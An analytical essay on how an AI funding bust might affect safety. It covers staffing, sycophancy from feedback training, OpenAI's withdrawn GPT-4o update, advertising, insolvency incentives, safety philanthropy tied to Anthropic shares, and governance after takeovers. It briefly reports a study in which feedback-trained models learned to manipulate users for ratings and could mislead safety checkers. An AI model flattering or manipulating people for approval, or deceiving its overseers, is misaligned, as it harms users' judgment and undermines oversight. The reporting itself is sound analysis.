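SpaceX is a weak test of whether companies cut safety staff first, because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. SpaceX's rules on compute are better evidence of what might happen when money is tight. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) describes a New York Times report that Musk asked engineers to justify their use of chips, threatened to dismiss people who wasted them and put revenue per chip ahead of benchmark scores. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, reportedly for about $3.1 billion a month, so an idle chip means lost revenue. A safety experiment brings in no revenue, so it would score zero on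 revenue per chip, however useful its result.

How much such a rule burdens a company depends on the kind of bust. In a funding squeeze, customers still want AI, so the rent a company gives up by using its chips for safety experiments stays high. If demand fails, chips would sit idle and the experiments would cost little more than electricity, but the company might no longer be able to pay the people who run them.

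Companies might also try to replace safety staff with AI. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta explored cutting some teams by up to 60% and using AI agents instead, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when the agents fell short of expectations. If agents fell short in safety testing, it could take much longer for anyone to notice.

Companies usually stop hiring before they start firing, so job ads may give the earliest public warning of cuts to safety staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* points to a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job ads, which would show a fall in safety openings relative to other openings. The archive would not show a cut in the safety teams' compute, and Leike spoke publicly about the Superalignment team's shortage of compute only after he had resigned.

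## Would pressure for revenue make AI products less safe?

A developer could keep all its safety researchers and still sell more dangerous products. If it needed revenue quickly, it might design its chatbots to hold people's attention, or release new models before testing them properly. Designing for attention mostly harms users' judgment and relationships, and a thriving company may do it as readily as a failing one. Releasing models too early can cause a sudden disaster, and companies that may not survive are the most tempted to do it.

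### How training can produce flattery

Developers refine chatbots with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One possible signal for the score is whether users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback is useful, but people also like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on it will tend to flatter them, a behavior researchers call sycophancy.

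Tests before release can reinforce a chatbot's habit of praising users. In an A/B test, a company gives an update to a small group of users and compares their ratings and usage with other users'. If the group uses the chatbot more, the update looks like an improvement, whether people came back because it solved their problems or because it praised them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In an experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who got flattery were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the answers 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that removes flattery therefore risks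 losing users to competitors that keep it.

Training models on user approval could also make them harder to control. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that some language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate those users into giving good ratings. Many of these models scored little worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, but a model that has learned to mislead people for approval might also mislead the people who check whether it is safe.

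### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI's release process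 had no test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the users over the testers.

OpenAI had no shortage of investors at the time, so the episode shows that an ordinary wish to please users is enough to make a product less safe. The company has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. That promise would be harder to keep during a funding squeeze, when a popular update might bring in badly needed revenue.

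### Does heavy use harm people?

The best evidence on attention-seeking design comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made a model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activity. About 2,000 British adults then each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Even so, users of the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. The chatbots brought no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health.

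A short A/B test would therefore overstate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot in the long run, and it would not detect their growing attachment to it. A company that wants daily users has little reason to correct either mistake.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which people discussed personal problems with a chatbot for three weeks. Those who used a flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of seven, against 5.70 for those who used a neutral version, but they didn't spend less time with other people. When 500 other people tried three unlabelled versions, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

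It is harder to tell what heavy use does, because people decide for themselves how much to chat:

- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 ChatGPT users for four weeks. Those who used it longest each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even allowing for how they started. The study had no group without a chatbot.
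- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters and companions, twice about a year apart. Sustained use went with slightly lower well-being, mainly among people who also spent less time with others in person. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey.
- In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression.

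Lonely or depressed people may use chatbots more. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, warn against looking for a single cause, since genes and circumstances also contribute to mental illness. The experiments show fairly convincingly that design affects attachment, but the average harm looks small and its link to heavy use is unproven. A small effect still matters for a product with a billion users, though it is far less severe than the catastrophes that most concern AI safety researchers. Researchers gathered all this evidence during the boom, so a bust cannot have caused any of the harm they found.

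### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. Their annualized revenue was $100 million in March, according to Emarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and reached $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the adverts run in more than 40 countries. This growth came before the autumn sell-off. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) describes OpenAI as under pressure to justify an $852 billion valuation before selling shares to the public, so high expectations, like a lack of money, can push a company towards advertising.

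OpenAI says it labels adverts clearly, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't give advertisers access to private conversations. Even if it keeps those promises, it will earn more from adverts when people chat more. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) cites a forecast by New Street Research that commercial chats will grow from 45.9 billion this year to nearly 380 billion in 2030. Over the same period, the share of chats carrying adverts rises only from 20% to 28%, so most of the growth would have to come from more chats.

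On the other hand, most advertisers on ChatGPT now pay for clicks or for results such as sales. A lonely person who talks to the chatbot all evening and never clicks on anything uses OpenAI's computing power and earns it nothing. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI less reason to keep people chatting than it would if advertisers paid for every view.

A funding squeeze would probably bring more adverts, as TechRadar's *The AI bubble could burst without killing ChatGPT* predicts. Fewer than half of eligible American users see any, so there is plenty of room for more. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Adverts bring in $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar for each of the nearly 1.1 billion users who don't pay.

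But a company short of money could also limit free use, as TechRadar expects. This would reduce heavy use, so people who don't pay might become less dependent on the product, even as the company tried harder to keep paying users.

The promises about adverts might also weaken. Benji Shomair, who runs OpenAI's advertising business, said in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* that partners sometimes ask for things the company refuses to do. Refusing would be harder if those partners were leaving. Some already have reason to leave. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* reports that 52% of 30 brands tracked by the research firm Adthena struggled to recover what they spent.

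### Why a company near insolvency might gamble

Suppose a developer owes 100 and has a new model almost ready. If it tests the model carefully, the company will be worth 90. Its lenders will get all of that and its shareholders nothing. If it rushes the release, the company has an equal chance of being worth 140 or 20, depending on whether the model succeeds or fails badly. The average is 80, so rushing is the worse choice overall.

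The shareholders see it differently. If the gamble succeeds, they keep the 40 left over after paying the lenders. If it fails, they lose nothing they would otherwise have had. The gamble is worth 20 to them on average, while caution is worth nothing. For any company worth $V$ with debts of $D$, the shareholders' stake is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V - D,\ 0)]$$

Economists call this behaviour gambling for resurrection. The same calculation for smaller debts shows that the temptation starts well before insolvency:

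| Debts | Shareholders get, if careful | Shareholders get, if rushed | Lenders get, if careful | Lenders get, if rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 70 | 20 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 90 | 60 |

Shareholders prefer to rush whenever debts exceed 40, even though the careful company could repay up to 90 in full.

Debt weakens fines in the same way. Suppose a regulator would fine the company 20 if the rushed model failed. With no debts, the shareholders would bear the whole fine, and rushing would be worth 70 to them instead of 80. With debts of 100, the lenders would bear it, and the shareholders would have as much reason to rush as they would without the fine. The example also leaves out any harm to the public, which neither shareholders nor lenders would suffer.

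### Which developers might do this?

AI companies have taken on $570 billion of new debt this year, according to Persuasion. But the companies with the most worrying debts usually don't release frontier models. CoreWeave, for instance, would more likely gamble by building data centres without tenants than by releasing an unsafe model.

Anthropic is far from the most financially strained AI company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had about $131 billion before its share sale. The proceeds bring that to roughly $250 billion, about three and a half times the roughly $70 billion it has committed to spend in the next twelve months. But many of its later commitments are also firm. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that large parts of its computing agreements are non-cancelable or require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

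OpenAI is more exposed. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, and the Financial Times reported that the company expects to use up almost $280 billion in cash by the end of 2030. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its shareholders still have a great deal to lose. In a funding squeeze, that value could collapse while most of its $750 billion of computing commitments remained, which would move the company down the table. Unlike loan repayments, though, these payments would get OpenAI chips, and a supplier might prefer to renegotiate rather than lose its biggest customer.

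The example also leaves out the lenders' response. If the company owed 100, they could cancel the debt in exchange for three-quarters of the shares. If the company was then careful, the lenders would get 67.5 instead of the 60 they could expect from the gamble, and the old shareholders would get 22.5 instead of 20, so neither group would want to rush. But negotiating such a deal takes time and requires many lenders to agree, so a company could release its model before they finished.

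Managers rather than shareholders usually decide when to release a model, and they may care about their reputations or about safety itself. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders direct a special share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, so they could refuse a risk that other investors wanted to take. This protects the public only if the founders would rather lose the company than take that risk. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its business will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. A manager who believes that could justify rushing even at a very well-funded company.

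None of the leading developers has come close to insolvency in 2026, so nobody knows how any of them would behave.

### When customers pay for caution

Some sources of revenue give AI companies a reason to be careful. Businesses provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and most pay according to how much they use, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. At the current annualized rate of $81 billion, that would average about $4 billion a year each. If an Anthropic agent deleted one of these customers' databases, the company could easily lose more in business than a few weeks of extra testing would have cost.

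Investors may also accept some caution. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Anthropic later completed a record share sale.

Consumers sometimes reward restraint too. Anthropic mocked chatbot adverts in commercials during the Super Bowl, the most-watched sports event in the United States. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. But the commercials might have raised downloads whatever they were about.

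Subscriptions are somewhere between the two. A subscriber pays the same amount however much they chat, and longer chats cost the company more. So the company wants people to find the chatbot useful enough to renew, but has little reason to keep them chatting for hours. It can still profit from users' attachment, since someone who would miss a chatbot is less likely to cancel.

| Company | Main source of revenue | What it rewards | Likely response to a squeeze |
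|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Businesses that pay per use | Reliable work, and agents that do more of it | Protect large customers and sell more agent work |
| OpenAI | Businesses (over half) and subscribers, with about 2% from adverts | Reliability for businesses, renewal for subscribers, more chats for advertisers | More adverts, higher prices and less free use |
| Google and Meta | Advertising outside chatbots | Keeping people on their other products | Keep funding chatbots from profits, or add adverts to them |

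The figure for the business share of OpenAI's revenue comes from the market-data firm Sacra. If that share keeps growing, a financial squeeze would give OpenAI more reason to make its products reliable than its reputation as a consumer company suggests.

But a reliable product can still be unsafe. A bank that buys a coding agent wants code that works, and may not care whether the same model could help a stranger design a weapon. Charging by use also gives developers a reason to sell agents that take more steps with less supervision, because each step earns money. Such agents can do more damage if they pursue the wrong goal. So a company like Anthropic, though it may be less tempted to flatter lonely people, may be more tempted to sell autonomous agents before anyone knows how to control them.

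### Would customers adopt AI faster in a downturn?

If a bust caused a recession, customers might also become less careful. Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts* describes research by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu on jobs vulnerable to earlier waves of automation. Between 1990 and 2017, 88% of the fall in the share of Americans doing these jobs happened during recessions or in the months just before or after them. One explanation is that employers put off reorganising while business is good. In a recession they have to cut staff anyway, and when demand returns they buy machines or software instead of rehiring.

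If AI follows this pattern, a recession could increase sales even as investors withdrew. The extra revenue would help developers survive, so the loss of investment would slow them down less. But customers would be handing work to AI in a hurry, often after dismissing the people who knew the job well enough to notice the AI's mistakes.

The period covers only three recessions, and we can infer little from their timing about how much work AI could take over. Planet Money also notes that a downturn could leave businesses with less money to invest in AI. Customers can easily cut back on software they pay for by use, as some did when their bills rose early this year. In a demand failure, a recession would only give customers another reason to stop paying. Faster adoption is more likely in a funding squeeze, when struggling employers would still see AI as a way to replace staff.

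## What would happen to the money that pays for independent safety research?

If customers rushed to hand work to AI, it would help to have people outside the AI companies checking the systems. Most of those people work at nonprofits, universities and government institutes, which rely on grants or public budgets because few have much to sell. Many of their donors grew rich on technology shares, so a bust could put safety researchers out of work even if they had never worked for an AI company.

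### Who pays now

The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has made more than $8 billion in grants since 2014, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, but only a minority of that went to AI safety, with the rest going to global health, animal welfare and other causes.

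Nobody keeps a complete count of safety funding. The figures below cover different years and purposes, so they can't be added up.

| Funder | Rough scale | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | Over half of philanthropic safety grants in 2024 | Mostly Facebook wealth |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million in 2025, most of it for AI | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic |
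| Future of Life Institute | Spends from a gift worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 | Cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year as of 2025, mostly for its own staff and computing | Taxes |
| Employees of AI companies | Unknown | Salaries and shares |

The first row is Todd's estimate from late 2024, when philanthropic safety grants probably totaled a little over $100 million a year. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including some at right-leaning think tanks, even though technology shares were rising. Because there are so few large donors, one of them changing its priorities can do as much damage as a crash.

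OpenAI's nonprofit parent could eventually outspend all of them. It kept about 26% of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and it promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society from the risks of AI. But its wealth is a stake in a single unlisted AI company.

### Why grants might fall along with AI shares

In 2024 Todd argued that a crash in AI shares would hurt safety donors unusually badly. As far as he could tell, Good Ventures still owned Meta shares, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Other investments would probably fall at the same time, especially speculative ones such as cryptocurrency, so donors might lose half their capital. The public would also be less inclined to listen to people who had warned about AI. Charities would then cut projects and lose morale, which could lead to quarrels, bad press and a further fall in donations.

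Suppose a donor keeps a share $a$ of their wealth in AI companies and gives away a fixed percentage of the total each year. If AI shares fall by a fraction $d$ and everything else falls by $m$, the donor's grants fall by

$$a d + (1-a)m$$

A donor with half their wealth in AI would cut grants by 40% if AI shares fell 60% and everything else fell 20%. Many foundations soften such shocks by basing their spending on average wealth over several years. With a three-year average, the same crash would leave grants 13% below their previous level in the first year, 27% below in the second and 40% below in the third. That gives charities time to plan, but the full cut still comes unless prices recover.

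Todd expected a milder shortage than the one that followed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He thought a 50% fall in AI shares should hardly change how much money goes to AI safety, even if it lengthened his timelines by a couple of years, but he worried that donors would have less to give anyway.

### The shares that Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

When Todd wrote, Anthropic was worth roughly a hundredth of its value at listing. His argument matters more now because Anthropic's shares have become the biggest potential source of new charitable money in the field.

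In October Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund received 846,840,960 shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The board may add 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. After one rise, the fund could hold about 7% of a company worth 50% more, so its wealth would more than double. If the company lost half its value, the fund's wealth would halve. The fund therefore gains most in a boom, when donors are already rich.

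Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. According to the prospectus figures listed by Financial Express, they had about 1.67 billion shares between them after the share sale, 80% of which is about 1.34 billion. Both figures are slightly too high because about 1% of the total consists of stock options and restricted shares.

| Share price | 80% of the founders' shares | Public Benefit Fund | Yearly safety grants if 1% of both went to safety over ten years |
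|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | $127.2 billion | $80.4 billion | $208 million |
| $83 (offering price) | $111.1 billion | $70.3 billion | $181 million |
| $74 (price assumed in the prospectus) | $99.1 billion | $62.7 billion | $162 million |
| $16.60 (80% below the offering price) | $22.2 billion | $14.1 billion | $36 million |

A one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of the two commitments by about $2.2 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. At the low point six days later, the commitments had lost about $82 billion on paper, and by 1 December they had regained nearly all of it. I doubt that these swings changed any charity's budget.

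The last column depends much more on the 1%, which is a guess, than on the share price. If donors gave 10% to safety, they could still provide over $360 million a year after an 80% crash, several times the 2024 philanthropic total, but if they gave nothing to safety, a boom wouldn't increase that funding.

The fund will probably give a low percentage to independent safety research. Anthropic says it keeps research relevant to AI safety inside the company because that research also has commercial value. Its examples of what the fund might do are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers affected by AI. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which would exclude some campaigns for AI laws. The founders may be more interested in safety, but one of them plans to give to the Trump Accounts savings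 programme for children, according to the Treasury secretary.

### Pledged, transferred and spent

Charities can't yet spend most of this money. Mint describes the founders' pledges as non-binding, so a founder who changed their mind could keep the shares. The Public Benefit Fund holds its shares, but it is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic had not published the fund's governance rules when Sultan and Shah reported the plan in October (*Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*). Those rules will matter if Anthropic runs short of cash, because managers might then prefer to postpone the fund's grants or sell its shares for other purposes.

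Some shares are already in accounts at charities. The prospectus lists 4.6 million shares, worth about $384 million at the offering price, in donor-advised funds, and Dario Amodei has voting power over them. Donors to these funds can't take back what they put in, and they recommend grants from it later, but American law sets no deadline for spending the money.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches their gifts of equity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic says that a total of about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes. The fund and the founders account for 12% or 13%, so employees' gifts and the company's matches would have to supply most of the rest, something like $100 billion at the offering price. The company also pays its match in shares, so a fall in the share price reduces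 the value of both the gift and the match.

Certain employees could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, and more sales become possible after earnings announcements. But many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. If a crash came before then, they would still have nearly all their wealth in one company. After that, a charity could sell donated shares immediately, and a later crash would not reduce the proceeds.

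The founders do have cash. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, which comes to nearly $2 billion in total before fees. Based on the total Anthropic gave when the sale closed, they were the only existing owners who sold shares. They have not said how much of the money they will donate.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. But rich people often give more slowly than they promise. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

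### What happened when FTX collapsed

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. By the end of June that year, the FTX Future Fund had made about 260 grants and investments worth roughly $132 million, and AI safety was one of its main causes. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

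Some recipients never got money they had been counting on. Others faced demands to return money they had already received, because the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made shortly before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and in 2023 the bankrupt company's lawyers went to court to get records of those payments. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to repay about $27 million.

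Open Philanthropy filled part of the gap by inviting recipients who had lost their funding to apply for new grants. But it also paused most new commitments to work on long-term risks while it reconsidered how much it could afford. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, so the obvious replacement donor had become poorer in the same year, the kind of problem Todd later warned about. The shares nearly tripled in 2023, which must have helped end the shortage sooner.

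Unlike the collapse of FTX, which was a fraud, a fall in Anthropic's share price would not let anybody reclaim past grants. However, if Anthropic went bankrupt, American law would let its creditors' representatives try to recover gifts the company had made while insolvent in the previous two years, and state laws often reach back further. Gifts from employees' own holdings would be safer.

FTX also owned a stake in Anthropic. After going bankrupt, FTX sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay customers and other creditors. Anthropic was worth around $18 billion at the time. Donors who have to sell investments in a crisis also miss out on any later recovery in the price.

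Today's safety charities may be better prepared. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But a charity funded by many Anthropic employees still depends on one company if they all hold its shares. Coefficient Giving is also planning partly around the expected wealth. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities, to $1 billion, citing expectations of much more funding for such work. If that funding didn't arrive, Coefficient Giving would have to find the money elsewhere in its budget.

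### Could donors protect their grants?

Donors could easily protect safety grants from a bust if they acted before it. Three years of all philanthropic safety grants would cost less than $400 million at the 2024 rate of a little over $100 million a year. The founders' nearly $2 billion from the share sale would pay for more than 15 years. Even if the field has grown several times since 2024, a modest reserve in cash or government bonds would fund it through a long slump. So a bust threatens this money mainly because most potential donors haven't yet sold or given away their shares, and some may choose not to.

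Some donors keep AI shares as a form of insurance, known as mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise sharply when safety grants are most urgent. If it stalls, donors have less money, but the grants are also less urgent. Todd also thought that selling would be expensive. He estimated that a donor who held a general share index instead of AI companies could give up 90% of the returns in a world transformed by AI.

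Suppose a donor has 100 to invest, and it is equally likely that AI advances fast or that AI companies go bust. AI shares would turn the 100 into 180 if AI advances fast and 20 after a bust, while bonds would leave it at 100 either way. If a unit of grant money does one unit of good after a bust and three when AI is advancing fast, the shares would do 280 units of good on average and the bonds 200.

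Mission hedging works for a demand failure, in which the models disappoint. In a funding squeeze the technology still works and dangerous systems are only a year or so further away, so each unit of grant money might do nearly as much good as before the bust. If it does exactly as much, the shares and the bonds both average 300, but the shares are the worse choice. A field that loses 80% of its money must dismiss its most useful people, while one that gains 80% can't hire as many equally good ones. This autumn's sell-off has hurt borrowers more than it has hurt confidence in AI, so it looks more like a funding squeeze, the kind of bust that mission hedging protects against least.

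Government institutes have more secure funding because their budgets don't follow share prices, but a recession would reduce tax revenue. An institute that spends most of its money on its own staff is also a poor substitute for independent grants. Britain's Alignment Project does fund outside researchers. It began with £15 million in 2025 and reached £27 million in early 2026 with contributions from companies including OpenAI, so even this government programme depends partly on the industry.

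### Money from the companies under test

A bust might also make safety research more independent. Evaluators are groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. If an evaluator's donors own Anthropic shares, a damning report on Anthropic could lower the share price and shrink the evaluator's next grant, even if nobody decided to punish it. A 1% fall from the offering price would cut the combined value of the founders' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund by $1.8 billion.

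Critics of Todd's argument compared safety donors who invest in AI companies to climate donors who invest in oil. Such donors might oppose a pause in AI development, or persuade themselves that dangerous systems are further off, because doing so would protect their investments. One suggested remedy is to hold the shares in a charitable account so that the donor can't profit. Moskovitz and Tuna did something like this when they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year. The critics objected that a donor who hopes to give away a billion dollars still wants the company to do well.

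The people overlap too. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Karnofsky also led Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic. Shultz objects to rich effective altruists thinking they know better than everyone else where their money should go. He offers no evidence that a donor has altered a safety finding. Such interference would be hard to discover, because donors are more likely to influence which questions researchers ask than what answers they report.

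Some evaluators limit their financial dependence on developers. METR, for example, says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Apart from any reliance on donors, evaluators still depend on developers, who can decide what an evaluator sees.

I don't think a bust would loosen these ties much. Less money would be at stake, but fewer donors could replace one that took offence, and an evaluator close to running out of money would find it harder to turn down a developer's contract. Independence would improve only if governments or unrelated foundations stepped in, and some of them would be poorer too. An evaluator with five years of salaries already in the bank could criticise any developer without worrying about that developer's share price. Donors could fund such a reserve most cheaply while their shares are high,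 and many of Anthropic's employees will get their first real chance to do so in the spring.

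## Who would own the frontier after a bust, and would it be easier to govern?

A bust could also change who decides what evaluators see, because a developer that runs out of money may have to sell itself to a richer company. Regulators would then deal with different owners, and perhaps fewer of them.

### Who owns the chips and the developers?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, while xAI owned most of its own before SpaceX bought the company. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, so ownership became more concentrated while money was plentiful.

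The table measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

| Owner | Compute at the end of 2025 | Share of about 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | About 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | Under 6 million | 29% |

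The last row covers neoclouds, xAI, Chinese companies and a large group that Epoch AI can't break down. The estimates rely on company disclosures and analysts' guesses, and leave out chips smuggled into China. They are also nearly a year old, so if the stock has kept growing 2.5-fold a year, most of the chips in use today are missing from the table.

Cloud companies also own large stakes in the developers. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, the share sale would leave Amazon with 14.7% of Anthropic and Google with 13.7%, all in non-voting shares. Among the venture investors, ICONIQ Capital's stake was reportedly worth $17 billion and Menlo Ventures' more than $14 billion. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, though later funding rounds diluted its stake.

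Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.8% if it converted them all, but it has kept a cap on its ownership. Notes are debt, and lenders usually get paid before shareholders when a company fails. If Anthropic collapsed, Amazon could be one of its biggest creditors as well as its biggest outside shareholder and one of its main suppliers of compute.

### Which companies could change hands?

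OpenAI and SpaceX's AI group look the most exposed of the large developers, since both depend heavily on new funding. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams would come up for sale only if their parent companies gave up on them, which is hard to imagine without a long failure of demand for AI.

Anyone who bought OpenAI or Anthropic would get models, staff, customers and contracts to rent compute, but hardly any chips. Few could afford either company. Even if Anthropic's shares fell 80% below their offering price, it would be worth about $220 billion, so the realistic buyers are the hyperscalers, Nvidia and perhaps a government investment fund. Alphabet was worth $3.49 trillion in mid-November and could pay mostly in its own shares.

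Competition authorities might normally oppose such a deal. But American courts accept a failing-firm defence, which allows a merger if the target would otherwise fail and no buyer less harmful to competition is available. A bust would make this defence much easier to prove.

A buyer can also get most of what it wants without a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid the company a reported $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection survived as a smaller company with a different business.

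Neoclouds borrow against their chips, so if one failed, its lenders could take the chips. Banks and credit funds don't usually want to run data centres, so they would look for a tenant or a buyer. A hyperscaler might take over whole sites, while smaller buyers might take servers and move them elsewhere.

The sell-off of autumn 2026 has not forced any leading developer to sell itself. Ownership shifted slightly towards suppliers when chipmakers and cloud companies invested $26 billion in Anthropic during one of the worst weeks for AI shares. But Anthropic was in a strong position when it raised the money, so the deal is weak evidence of the terms a desperate company would accept.

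### Would special governance survive a takeover?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both empowered people without a normal investor's interests to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so they would have to act through the directors they choose.

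On most other matters, the co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes. Amazon's and Google's shares would generally gain votes if sold to an unrelated buyer, but someone who bought every share with ordinary votes would still hold only 49.9%. A hostile takeover therefore looks almost impossible while the founders stick together.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, so the trustees probably couldn't stop a friendly takeover that both groups wanted. Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its power. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that even if the Trust's special shares passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. But those provisions only require directors to balance that benefit against shareholders' interests, which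 leaves them a lot of discretion.

All these protections are tied to one company's shares and charter. In a bankruptcy, a court could let the company sell its models to another firm, which would get them without the Trust, the founders' share or the charter. The effect would be much the same if another firm hired the staff and licensed the models, as Microsoft did with Inflection. The Trust would still exist, but the company it controlled would have little left.

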